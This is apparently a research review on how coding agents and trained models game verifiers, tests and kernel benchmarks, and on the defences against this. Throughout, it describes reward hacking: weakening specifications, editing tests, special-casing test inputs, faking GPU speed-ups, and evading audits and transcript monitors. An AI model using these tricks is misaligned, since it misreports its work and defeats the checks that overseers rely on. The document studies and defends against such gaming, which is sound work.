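A proof covers every input these programs could receive, whereas a test checks a program only on the inputs its generator produces. An agent that can read the generator knows exactly where the range of those inputs ends. Suppose a pricing test draws baskets from £1 to £100 in whole pounds. A program could pass with 100 stored prices, or with a rule that stops working at £101. Storing answers is impractical when the range is large, since there are about 10 trillion possible lists of ten keys from 1 to 20. But a program that sorts only the first ten records and drops the rest will pass on all of those lists.

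*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a related shortcut in reasoning tasks that ask a model to find a general rule. Models trained with a verifier satisfied its check case by case without learning the rule. No one seems to have measured a similar effect in programs tailored to the inputs a generator can produce, so the risk there is an inference.

### When the agent writes the properties

Take program C from the sorting example, which keeps the first record with each key and drops the rest. A good property for the task is that, for every list xs,

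sort(xs) is in order, and sort(xs) is a permutation of xs

If the generator draws ten records with keys from 1 to 20, most lists contain a repeated key, so C fails almost at once. An agent could get C to pass by making any one of these changes:

| What the agent changes | The test after the change | Why C passes |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition | sort(xs) is in order | Nothing checks for missing records |
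| Precondition | If all the keys in xs are different, sort(xs) is in order and is a permutation of xs | The test discards every list that would expose the fault |
| Generator | The original property, with keys drawn from a million values | Repeated keys almost never occur |
| Treatment of failures | The original property, but the agent labels each failure a test error | The failures no longer count against the program |

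A property is vacuous if no program can fail it, either because its postcondition is true of any output or because its precondition excludes every input. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, explains how training can encourage vacuous ones. A vacuous specification is easy to verify, so it can score higher than a meaningful one that the verifier fails to prove. The model may then need many updates to rediscover useful specifications. SpecRL gives a score of zero to vacuous specifications, to unproved assumptions, and to any change in the program itself.

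That rule would not catch the changes in the table, because each weakened test still rejects some wrong programs. The new precondition would be easier to notice than the narrowed generator. Only about 6.5% of the generated lists have ten different keys, so with the precondition QuickCheck would reach its limit of 1,000 candidates after about 65 valid tests and report the shortfall. With the narrowed generator, it would report 100 passes as usual.

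The same edits can be legitimate repairs. Claessen and Hughes had to add a precondition to a property that rejected correct programs. Requiring the keys in a list to be different is a repair if the user's lists never contain repeated keys, but it games the check if they do.

A failing test is as ambiguous as a passing one, because either the program or the test may be wrong. The agents that Shukla and colleagues describe write Hypothesis tests, run them, and triage the failures, which includes judging whether the program or the test is at fault. An agent that also wrote the program could dismiss any failure by blaming the test. But the test often is at fault. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) reran 18 failed model-written tests in faithful copies of the original software environments and traced the failures to faulty tests.

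### Changing the question in a formal proof

The most detailed evidence on weakened properties comes from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. They trained Qwen models to write programs and prove that they meet a given specification. The tasks come from DafnyBench, which uses Dafny, and SWE-Proof, which uses Python programs that model the behaviour required by real bug reports. The model has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, see which parts of the proof failed, and revise its work.

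A model can raise its reward by changing the question the verifier answers. It can weaken a postcondition until it is trivially true, strengthen a precondition until it excludes the difficult inputs, or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. Ma, Zhang and colleagues therefore audit every submission in two ways:

- A specification check extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. It ignores comments and layout but rejects any clause that the model has weakened, strengthened, dropped or added.
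- A proof check looks for constructs that make the verifier accept a statement without proof. It allows those that the task's author wrote.

The audit outranks the verifier, because a submission that fails it scores below an honest partial proof even if the verifier accepts it.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
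| Specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Unproved assumption | −2 or lower |

In one episode, the model had to complete the proof of a function that removes odd numbers from a list. On its third attempt, it submitted an essentially empty program. The verifier reported success because there was nothing left to prove, but the audit found the specification missing and the submission scored −0.6. The empty submission looks like an accident, since the model's written reasoning was about adding a condition to a loop, but a reward based on the verifier alone would still have reinforced it.

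In another episode, the model's behaviour was clearly deliberate. It worked out that the specification was impossible to satisfy, then used an unproved assumption to complete the proof. After the audit penalised it, the model considered whether a differently phrased assumption would pass the check. This exposes a weakness in the audit's proof check, which can find only the constructs on its list. The specification check is stronger because it can compare the specification with the original.

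Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the model. The rate fell in every run. For the largest model it fell to near zero, and it ended at 0.4% when that model wrote code for SWE-Proof. Not all of the early failures were attempts to cheat. In the odd-number episode, for instance, the audit also rejected the model's first attempt, which replaced a `for` loop with a `while` loop although the task allowed changes only to the proof.

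By the end of training, the largest model's code passed both the verifier and the audit on 93.5% of the held-out DafnyBench tasks, up from 66.1%, and on all of the held-out SWE-Proof tasks, up from 56.3%. Weakened specifications can't explain these gains, since they fail the audit. The figures are slightly inflated because Ma, Zhang and colleagues used the same held-out tasks to choose the best version of each model. They also tested a pass-or-fail reward, which reached 71.0% on DafnyBench, but that comparison measures the value of partial credit. None of their comparisons removes the audit, so how much gaming it prevented is unknown.

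The lesson should also apply to property-based tests, because a tested property also has a precondition and a postcondition, which an agent can weaken in the same ways. A property-based test also has a generator and a procedure for handling failures, so an audit would have to cover the range of inputs, the number of runs, and any setting that skips a test, as well as the properties.

Even a protected specification may not cover the whole task. In another experiment, the model also had to fix the bug in the real project. By the end, 88.1% of its SWE-Proof programs passed the verifier and the audit, but only 72.5% of its fixes passed the project's hidden tests.

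### Tests that no correct program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat by giving them tests that contradict their task descriptions. They made two versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench: a "one-off" version, with one expected answer changed, and a "conflicting" version, with an added check that contradicts an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that the developers' own fix failed the changed tests. They told agents not to modify the tests and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

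GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on LiveCodeBench's short, self-contained problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

The agents used four methods, each of which exploits something the test takes for granted:

- Some edited the tests, which the agents were able to do.
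- Some changed how the program's values compare, so that a wrong value counted as equal to the expected one.
- Some kept a record of earlier calls, so that the same input gave different answers at different times.
- Some recognised the test's input and treated it as a special case.

Special-casing single inputs should be much less useful against a property-based test, because the test draws new inputs. The other three methods could still work just as well, though Zhong and colleagues did not try them on properties.

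When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and prevented agents from editing them. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop other ways of cheating. Letting agents flag a faulty task and stop cut the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

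These rates are somewhat uncertain because some of the changed test files don't run. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason. An agent could not pass these tasks without changing the broken file, and one that only repaired it could have been counted as cheating.

Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a smaller experiment on newer models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 short Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicts the description. Each model made 120 attempts, some after messages about repeated failure or a threatened shutdown.

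| Model | Attempts that cheated | Attempts that edited the tests | Cheating attempts that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 9 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 18 | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 0 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0 | 0 of 120 |

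The cheating was partly due to the instructions, which told the agent to follow the specification but also that the task was accepted when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added an instruction that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. Much of the original cheating therefore seems to depend on how a model resolves a conflict the user left open. Clear instructions aren't always enough, though, since GPT-5's 54% cheating rate on ImpossibleBench came with the strictest wording Zhong and colleagues tried.

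*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* compared how often successive models' apparent solutions to SWE-Bench Pro tasks involved reward hacking. The rate rose from 1.9% for GPT-5.1 to 68.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 24.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73.5% for Claude Fable 5, then dropped for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The comparison did not control for whether agents could reach the internet or a project's history, where they might find the original fix, so some of these changes may reflect differences in access.

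The closest equivalent of an impossible test in property-based testing is an invalid property, such as the earlier rule that each key must be greater than the one before it. Program C satisfies that rule by deleting the user's records, so it loses data from every list with a repeated key. This could do more damage than cheating on a fixed test by special-casing one example, which may leave the program's behaviour on every other input unchanged.

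### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

Making properties read-only prevents an agent from weakening the ones it was given. ImpossibleBench supports this for example-based tests, and the near-disappearance of audit failures supports it for proofs. But only 27 of the 467 cheating attempts in Ozer and Nti's experiment edited the test file, so protecting the file would not have stopped most of the cheating. The remaining attempts changed the program to fit a wrong test, and addressing those requires a way to report the test and have someone correct it.

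Requiring a set of properties to reject mutants is the natural countermeasure to trivial programs and vacuous properties. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gives an example from ordinary unit tests. GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes messages in a mailbox. It used two messages the program had already seen and checked that the function returned 0, made no calls and left both messages in place. These checks still passed when the benchmark replaced the function's body with a line that returned 0. The reference tests failed on this empty version because they used cases in which the function should delete, move or mark messages.

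*Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) tested model-written properties for programs that run on blockchains. For several of these programs, no model under any prompt wrote properties that caught a single mutant. This is evidence of weak properties rather than deliberate gaming, but a requirement to catch mutants would reject such properties whether or not the weakness was deliberate.

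*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) notes that catching mutants correlates with catching real faults. But many mutants simply crash, so an agent could meet a quota of caught mutants with properties that only look for exceptions. It would be better to include programs a lazy agent might write, such as ones that return an empty list, return the input unchanged, or drop repeated keys. Ma, Zhang and colleagues similarly filtered the hidden checks they used to score proofs. Before training, they removed every check that the program already passed without any work from the model, which was about two-thirds of the checks on DafnyBench.

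To detect a narrowed generator, a tester can measure which inputs it produces and which parts of the program they run. *SCATE* (2026) describes an agent, Gemini CLI, that reported its tests for a Java parser as "generated and verified" when they had covered only 31% of the program's branches. Those were unit tests, but the same measurement would help with program C, because the code that drops repeated keys would almost never run with keys drawn from a million values. Coverage can't reveal missing code. If a pricing program ignores vouchers and the generator never produces one, the test can run every line and still miss the fault. The tester should therefore list the kinds of input in the user's request, such as repeated keys or baskets with vouchers, and require a minimum number of each. A second, hidden generator with a wider range would help against programs tailored to the first, much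 as SpecBench's held-out tests exposed programs tailored to the visible ones.

Settling the properties before the code exists prevents an agent from writing them to match its own mistakes. Shukla and colleagues favour this order and derive properties from the specification instead of the finished code. Canedo's air traffic simulator provides direct evidence that properties should not depend on the code. When he deliberately made a sound property take its expected value from the program under test, it stopped catching four of 19 mutants. He points out that standard checks for vacuous properties would miss this fault because the property still makes a genuine comparison.

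*Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, however, found no case in which a test written after seeing a patch accepted that patch but rejected the reference fix, and tests written without seeing the patch performed worse. The study covered only 32 cases, and a separate reviewer wrote the tests, so it is weak evidence about agents that test their own code. A reasonable compromise is to choose a core set of properties first, then let the agent add others but not remove or weaken any.

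When an agent blames a failure on the test, an independent reviewer should decide whether that is right, since the agent can usually offer a plausible excuse. Another model may not be reliable enough to do this. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models check agents' transcripts for cheating, the monitors caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. One monitor accepted an agent's claim that its code preserved "backward compatibility", although the task was to stop using the old behaviour. A stricter rule would keep every failing input in the test suite until a person, or a reviewer that did not write the program, can identify the part of the user's request that makes the input invalid.

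## How agents satisfy comparisons with a reference without doing the work

An agent usually can't weaken a reference implementation the way it can weaken a property, because the reference's behaviour is fixed, but it can still pass the comparison without doing the task. Someone who asks for a new version of a working program wants something the old one lacks, such as speed, and matching outputs don't show that the agent provided it. The best-documented case is writing faster code for graphics processors, where a model is rewarded for matching the original program's outputs and for running faster.

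### How a kernel earns its reward

A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations at once. AI researchers often program GPUs through PyTorch, a Python library of ready-made operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each operation runs one or more kernels, which are functions that many threads run in parallel on the GPU. To speed up an operation, an engineer can write a new kernel in a language such as CUDA or Triton.

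PyTorch normally runs operations one at a time and writes each result to memory before starting the next. A new kernel can be faster by fusing operations, which means doing a whole chain of them in a single pass, and the reward should encourage this kind of work. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GELU, a function that PyTorch calculated with seven kernels. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote one kernel that did all seven steps and ran 8.5 times as fast.

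The standard benchmark, KernelBench, has 250 problems: 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete neural networks. The model receives a PyTorch program and writes a replacement with its own kernels. The benchmark runs both programs on the same random inputs, accepts the replacement if the outputs agree within a tolerance, and compares the running times. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model on 180 of these problems. A kernel that fails the comparison scores 0, and one that passes scores

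S = 0.3 + T_PyTorch / T_kernel

where each T is a running time. A correct kernel that is as fast as PyTorch scores 1.3, and one that is twice as fast scores 2.3. The score has no upper limit, and an easy way to cut a program's running time is to leave out some of the work.

### Letting the reference do the work

In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Baronio and colleagues found that the model often copied the PyTorch program, inherited its method, or called it inside an error-handling block. These programs matched the reference because they ran the reference's code. QwQ-32B, a stronger base model, took a less obvious shortcut on chains of operations. It fused the steps that needed little compute and left the compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch.

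Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, recorded six shortcuts at the company Makora, where they trained GPT-5 to write Triton kernels:

- The program calls the PyTorch operation and uses no kernel of its own.
- It calls the PyTorch operation, then passes the result through a kernel that only copies it.
- It adds kernels that change nothing, for example by adding zero or multiplying by one.
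- It runs a real kernel but ignores the result.
- It puts a real kernel behind a condition that is never met, so the PyTorch operation always runs.
- It defines a kernel but never calls it.

All six can give correct answers, so the comparison is accurate about their behaviour, but it doesn't test which code did the calculation. The browser tests in *Building to the Test* similarly didn't test whether the demo used the library.

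Tehrani and colleagues use two defences. The first is a check that starts from the part of the program that the test calls, follows every name it finds in the code, and gives no reward unless it reaches a kernel. It catches programs that have no kernel or never mention the one they define. It would probably miss the other four shortcuts, because programs that use them refer to a kernel by name, even if the kernel never runs. The second defence, meant for those four, is a GPT-5 judge with a prompt that describes the known shortcuts. Tehrani and colleagues also started training from GPT-5, so the judge may share some of the trained model's blind spots.

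A more direct check would be to disable the kernel and repeat the comparison, as in the Angular study. This would detect programs whose output doesn't depend on the kernel. It would miss kernels that copy the result or add zero to it, because disabling them changes the output.

Baronio and colleagues used a stricter rule, giving zero reward to any program that used PyTorch's functional operators. This stops the model from leaving the convolution in PyTorch, but it can also reject sensible programs. PyTorch's matrix multiplication uses a highly optimised library, so a good engineer might keep it and fuse only the steps around it. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) requires only that at least one new kernel carry out a complete operation. That allows the engineer's program, but it also seems to allow QwQ-32B's shortcut. The speed measure then has to separate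 the two, since a program that fuses only steps that take little time should gain little speed.

### Inputs that cannot tell two programs apart

ReLU, a simple neural network operation, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench tested it on a 4,096 by 393,216 table of random numbers between 0 and 1. None was negative, so the correct output was always identical to the input.

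The benchmark's standard prompt includes the code that generates the inputs, so GPT-5.5 had the information it needed to work this out. Its program returned the input unchanged if it had exactly those dimensions, and ran a real ReLU kernel for any other size. The shortcut passed the comparison, and the benchmark reported a 374-fold speed-up, the largest that Zhang and colleagues observed.

No number of random inputs from the same positive range could have exposed the ReLU shortcut. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) judged the usual five random inputs too few and used 1,000 in *CUDA-L1*, a system that trains a model to write faster kernels, but that would not have helped here. Testing other sizes would also have missed the shortcut, because the program would have switched to its genuine kernel.

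Zhang and colleagues instead kept the size and changed the values. They tested each program on the original inputs and on three hidden versions, with every number multiplied by 3, by 0.01 or by −1. With the signs reversed, ReLU should return only zeros, but GPT-5.5's program returned the negative numbers and failed. They call the shortcut deliberate, which seems right because the program contained a working kernel and skipped it only when the input matched the test.

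The hidden inputs also exposed what look like honest mistakes. One kernel calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. This was accurate enough for inputs between 0 and 1, but rounding errors became serious when the inputs were three times as large. We therefore can't count every failure on hidden inputs as gaming.

### Loose tolerances and empty problems

The comparison needs some tolerance because a parallel kernel adds numbers in a different order from PyTorch, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. Zhang and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.001. Reducing it to 0.0001 cuts the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solves from 99% to 83%, and they argue that the stricter limit rejects valid kernels. A stricter limit can also make a model look better at writing fast code. GPT-5.5's average speed-up on these problems rises from 0.90 to 1.25, because many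 of the rejected kernels are slow ones that add up long lists of numbers.

A looser tolerance lets some wrong programs through. In one problem, the program must compute the average error of about a billion predictions, each with a label of 1 or −1. Kimi K2.6 wrote a program that ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch but matched the predictions with the wrong labels. Because the predictions and labels were random and unrelated, the mismatch changed the average too little to exceed the tolerance, and the program passed on the hidden inputs too. This may have been an ordinary indexing mistake. A tester could have exposed it by generating predictions that depended on their labels.

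No comparison of outputs with the reference can expose a shortcut that is correct for every input. Three KernelBench programs always return zero, in one case because the program subtracts a number from itself. GPT-5.5 recognised all three and wrote programs that return zeros without doing the computation, which is correct for every input. The reported speed-ups were 34, 71 and 235 times. Zhang and colleagues removed these problems from the benchmark, as did Tam and colleagues.

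Researchers disagree about less extreme cases. Tam and colleagues also excluded eight problems in which algebra removes most of the calculation, while Zhang and colleagues kept at least three of the eight and treated the algebra as legitimate. Li and colleagues present as a success a similar simplification that made one matrix calculation 64 times as fast. The disagreement is about purpose, since a user who wants a fast program should welcome the algebra, but a researcher measuring how well a model writes kernels may not want to count it.

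### Borrowed answers and hidden running time

A program can also pass by reusing the reference's results. If the test runs the PyTorch reference first and then frees the memory that held its output, the GPU may allocate the same memory to the next program. A program that requests space for its output but never writes to it may then return the correct answer left there by the reference. Tam and colleagues prevent this by keeping the reference's output in place until the comparison is finished, so its memory can't be reused. A program can still store its own earlier results, but a tester can make those useless by changing the input values on every run, including the timed ones.

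Other shortcuts distort the speed measurement without affecting the comparison. A GPU can work through several queues of tasks, called streams. During training, Li and colleagues' model learned to create extra streams, and KernelBench reported an 18-fold speed-up although the calculation was no faster. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program starts the calculation on a second stream and returns at once, so a timer that covers only the main stream stops almost immediately. The calculation finishes before the test compares the outputs, so the answers are correct, and better inputs or a tighter tolerance would not expose the shortcut. The tester has to wait for all the work to finish before stopping the timer.

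A slow baseline can inflate the speed-up even when the model has done nothing wrong. Recent Nvidia GPUs have special circuits that multiply matrices much faster with a small loss of precision. PyTorch can use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers if the programmer changes one setting, but KernelBench timed PyTorch with that setting off. A kernel could then appear much faster just by using these circuits, though most engineers would already have turned the setting on.

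### How many speed-ups survived

Zhang and colleagues corrected the baseline, added the hidden inputs and tested seven models. They took the fastest correct program from five attempts at each problem. GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. No other model did better than 0.80.

Most of this fall came from correcting the baseline, not from catching gaming. On chains of operations, the corrected baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden inputs lowered it only to 0.85. The hidden inputs mattered more on single operations, where they cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline correction brought it down to 0.90. These averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of extreme values, but removing the ReLU program alone would still lower 1.37 to about 1.29. That shortcut therefore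 accounts for roughly two-fifths of the drop that the hidden inputs caused.

Many individual speed-ups survived. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, and the other models did so on 40% to 51%. Zhang and colleagues then had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, review 453 surviving kernels from five of the models. Both judges flagged six of these. After a manual review, Zhang and colleagues decided that two were legitimate and four, or 0.9% of the 453, were hacks.

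The count of four is only a rough guide. One of the four programs computes the running product of a long row of numbers and stops once the product reaches zero. Every later product must also be zero unless the row contains an infinity or an invalid value, so the program is correct for ordinary numbers. The count also leaves out eight kernels that only Claude flagged. Zhang and colleagues describe these as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance, so they are false acceptances too.

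### What each defence closes

| Defence | Shortcut it closes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden inputs with other signs and sizes of number | Answers that are right only for the visible range | Errors that cancel out in an average |
| Leaving the input generator out of the prompt | Shortcuts based on known test values | Shortcuts the model finds by guessing or from feedback |
| Keeping the reference's output in memory until the comparison ends | Reading the answer from reused memory | Results the program stored itself |
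| Banning or limiting library operations | Calling or copying the reference | Kernels that do only trivial work, if the ban is partial |
| Running the timer and the comparison in separate processes | Altering the timer or the comparison | Wrong answers within the tolerance |
| Timing until the final answer arrives | Work hidden on other streams or threads | Work the program really does skip |

Random inputs are most useful when the model can't predict their range. When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and settings from the prompt and had the models write new kernels for the four remaining hacks, none of those hacks still worked. But they point out that writing a fast kernel often requires knowing the size of its input. A reasonable compromise would be to disclose the sizes but not the range of values.

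They also suggest having a language model read each finished kernel, look for assumptions such as "all the numbers are positive", and write adversarial inputs that break them. This would have caught the ReLU shortcut without anyone thinking of negative numbers in advance. The model writing the kernels should not see which hidden inputs it failed on, or it could adjust its kernel to those inputs without fixing the fault.

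Huang and colleagues combine several defences by testing each kernel inside the software that will use it. They took 31 tasks from code changes that developers had accepted into PyTorch and two systems for running language models, vLLM and SGLang. After the ordinary unit tests, they install the new kernel, run a complete language model with it, and measure how accurately and how quickly the model answers. They argue that this closes three groups of shortcuts:

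- A separate program times each request until the response arrives, so work hidden on another stream still counts.
- The language model uses the kernel's output thousands of times on changing data, so stored answers soon cause errors.
- The timer and the accuracy test run in separate processes, where the kernel can't alter them.

This conclusion is inferred from the design, since Huang and colleagues don't measure how often agents try these shortcuts or succeed. A kernel that handed the work back to PyTorch could also still give correct answers, and it would fail only if it was too slow. Full-framework tests probably also take too long to run on every attempt in training. Even with simpler tests, Tehrani and colleagues saved more than 227 hours of evaluation in three weeks by not testing the same program twice.

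The results show that comparing a single kernel with its reference can miss a lot. Across five models, 67 of 155 attempts passed all their unit tests, but only 29 of those also preserved the language model's accuracy and came within 2% of the speed of the developers' own version. Most of the other 38 were probably not gaming the tests. One kernel, for example, added partial results in an order that varied from run to run and rounded them differently from the reference. The errors were tiny, but they built up over dozens of layers and thousands of steps until the language model did worse on a set of mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues conclude that no tolerance chosen for the kernel alone could reliably prevent this, because the acceptable error depends on the model that uses the kernel.

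### Whether gaming falls as models improve

Baronio and colleagues expect gaming when a task is too hard for the model, and the advantage formula for GRPO, the training method they used, shows why. Suppose 15 of a model's 16 attempts fail and one copies the reference. The copy has an advantage of about 3.9, so training reinforces it strongly. If eight of the 15 are instead correct kernels that match PyTorch's speed, the copy's advantage falls to about 0.9, the same as theirs. If those kernels are faster than PyTorch, the copy's advantage is lower than theirs. Training therefore reinforces copying less when the model is more capable.

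Recent models can often beat PyTorch without obvious cheating, and an agent that can do this has little reason to submit a copy of the reference. With Tam and colleagues' safeguards in place, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged 2.16 times PyTorch's speed on 50 KernelBench problems after 50 rounds of refinement on each.

However, some shortcuts are much faster than any kernel that does the work. Suppose one of 16 attempts uses a shortcut to get a 374-fold speed-up, seven match PyTorch's speed and eight fail. Under Baronio and colleagues' score, the correct kernels have an advantage of −0.25 and the failures −0.26, so training discourages both almost equally. Tehrani and colleagues limit the reward to between 0 and 1, which keeps extreme speed-ups from hiding the difference between correct and failed kernels. With their formula and the same GRPO calculation, the correct kernels would have an advantage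 of about 0.8 and the failures −0.9. The shortcut would still have the highest advantage, at 2.2.

Finding a shortcut like this may also take more skill. GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and to write its ReLU program it had to notice that the inputs were never negative and add a fallback for other sizes. QwQ-32B's shortcut was more selective than the smaller model's copying. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* found a rise in reward hacking in ordinary programming tasks, which supports this idea, although the comparison was uncontrolled and the rate fell in the newest models.

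Better models will probably copy the reference less often, but there is little reason to expect them to stop exploiting narrow inputs or faulty timers. The kernel studies used different models, prompts and safeguards, so we can't tell from them whether the overall rate of gaming is rising or falling. To find out, researchers could give successive models the same problems and prompts, with the same known gaps in the test, and count confirmed shortcuts of each kind. They should report separate results for problems the model can solve without shortcuts and problems it can't, because if Baronio and colleagues' explanation is right, gaming will fall only on the first group.

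## Where properties come from and how good model-written ones are

A reference implementation already contains the behaviour a tester wants, but whoever writes a property must first find out what the program should do. A model may deliberately weaken its properties, but an honest model can also write bad ones if it relies on the wrong source or misreads the right one.

Suppose a shop asks for 20% off baskets of £50 or more, and an agent writes a program that gives the discount only above £50. If a model writes a property based on the code, the property will require 20% off baskets over £50 and full price for all others. The program will pass on every basket because the property contains the same mistake. If the model works from the shop's request instead, the property will require a £50 basket to cost £40, and the program will fail.

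But the request may leave things out. If it doesn't mention orders for −2 items, a property based on it alone probably won't test them, while a model that reads the code may find that the program accepts any number. Documentation can be as good a guide as the request if people have relied on it for years. But a comment the agent wrote alongside its code probably repeats any mistake in the code.

### Properties from code and documentation

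*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looks for bugs in existing Python packages. It reads a module's code, its documentation and the places where other code calls it, then writes Hypothesis tests and runs them. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the fault is in the program or the test. Its instructions limit it to properties explicitly supported by the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it.

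The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, examined 933 modules in 100 packages and wrote 984 bug reports at $5.56 each. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 reports and judged 28 (56%) to be real bugs, 16 of them worth reporting to the maintainers. They drew the 50 from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest, so the rate for all 984 is probably lower. If none of the other 20% were real, it would be about 45%. The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed their verdicts (κ = 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

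One real bug was in NumPy, a numerical library. A function that samples from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative numbers because of rounding, and the maintainers merged a fix. In other cases the agent misjudged the intended behaviour. It reported that a function that calculates the date of Easter did not always return a Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was deliberate because the function supports different calendars. It also expected a class called `LookupDict` to behave like a Python dictionary, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it was never meant to.

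Naziri and colleagues used the same agent, with the newer Claude Opus 5, on ten programs in five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers, and engines that run language models. They had a model label the source of the property in 500 of the agent's tests. By these labels, 78% of the properties came from documentation and 14% from code. For the language-model engines, 56% came from documentation and 38% from code. The labels are rough, since a second model agreed on the source for only 75% of the tests it checked. About half of the documentation was text inside the programs, such as the descriptions programmers write at the top of functions. In new software written by an agent, the agent would have written that text as well as the code.

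In established software, documentation can help reveal faults that are hard to see in the code. The manual for cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule, describes a notation for running a job every second day of the week, starting on Sunday. Such a job should never run on a Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules and compared the model's schedule with the one cronie listed, which included midnight on a Monday.

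Documented behaviour can also be hard to observe. For example, cronie does not report whether it has read a line as a job or as a setting. One test determined this by putting 1,000 settings, the most cronie allows, before the line. Cronie then reports an error only if it reads the line as another setting.

Naziri and colleagues filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers confirmed 109, rejected three and had not yet decided on the other 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and others had independently reported the remaining 44. Only 24 of the 180 reports described crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. The rest described wrong results, which a test can catch only if it includes some information about the correct results.

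The small number of rejections is weak evidence that the agent's properties are good, because a model had discarded failures it judged false, and the researchers read and reproduced every bug before reporting it. In a separate sample of 30 unfiltered test failures, the researchers judged only nine to be real. A developer who sent every failure back to a coding model would therefore be asking it to fix a lot of working code.

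### Properties from a specification

Shukla and colleagues tested 25 web applications that Claude models had built from product requirements documents. Their method, Spec-Driven PBT, gives an agent both the requirements and the code, but the agent must write its first list of properties before opening the code. It then reads the code to find inputs that might break those properties. It may add new properties at this stage, but must not treat the code's behaviour as correct. They compared this method with a version of Maaz and colleagues' agent that saw only the code. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 5.

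The two methods found 169 candidate bugs. Both found 70 of them, Spec-Driven PBT alone found 56, and the code-only agent alone found 43. The bugs that only one method found differed in kind:

| Kind of bug | Found only by Spec-Driven PBT | Found only by the code-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed or out-of-range input | 9 | 21 |
| Wrong calculation, search result or rule | 15 | 8 |
| Out-of-date, lost or impossible data | 19 | 5 |
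| Operations that overlap or stop halfway | 7 | 4 |
| Access, identity and unsafe content | 6 | 5 |

One bug that only Spec-Driven PBT found was in a photo-sharing application. According to the requirements, following a public account takes effect immediately. The agent tested this from six starting points, such as having followed the account before or having been blocked by it. The program failed when someone had asked to follow a private account that later became public. The old request stayed pending, and following the account again did not clear it.

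The code-only agent found a bug in how an events application handled usernames. The registration form checked the name as typed, but the program converted some unusual characters before storing it, so a user whose name contained them could register but not log in. The requirements did not mention the conversion, and the agent found the bug by noticing that two parts of the code were inconsistent.

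When two parts of a program conflict, the code alone may not show which is right. Both agents found such a conflict in a chat application. Under the requirements, a member with the right permission can remove another member of equal rank. The server allowed this, but the information sent to the user's screen marked it as forbidden. The code-only agent tested only that the two matched, and it suggested making the server forbid the removal too, which would have passed the test but broken the requirement. Spec-Driven PBT correctly identified the information sent to the screen as the error.

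Claude Opus 5 did most of the judging in this study, deciding which failures were real bugs and which came from the same bug. It did this in separate sessions, without being told which method had produced each test. Two of the researchers checked 25 candidates and judged all of them genuine, though they were unsure whether four mattered in practice. With only 25 cases, up to about 14% of the candidates could still be false. The same model had also written the tests, so it might have misread a requirement the same way both times.

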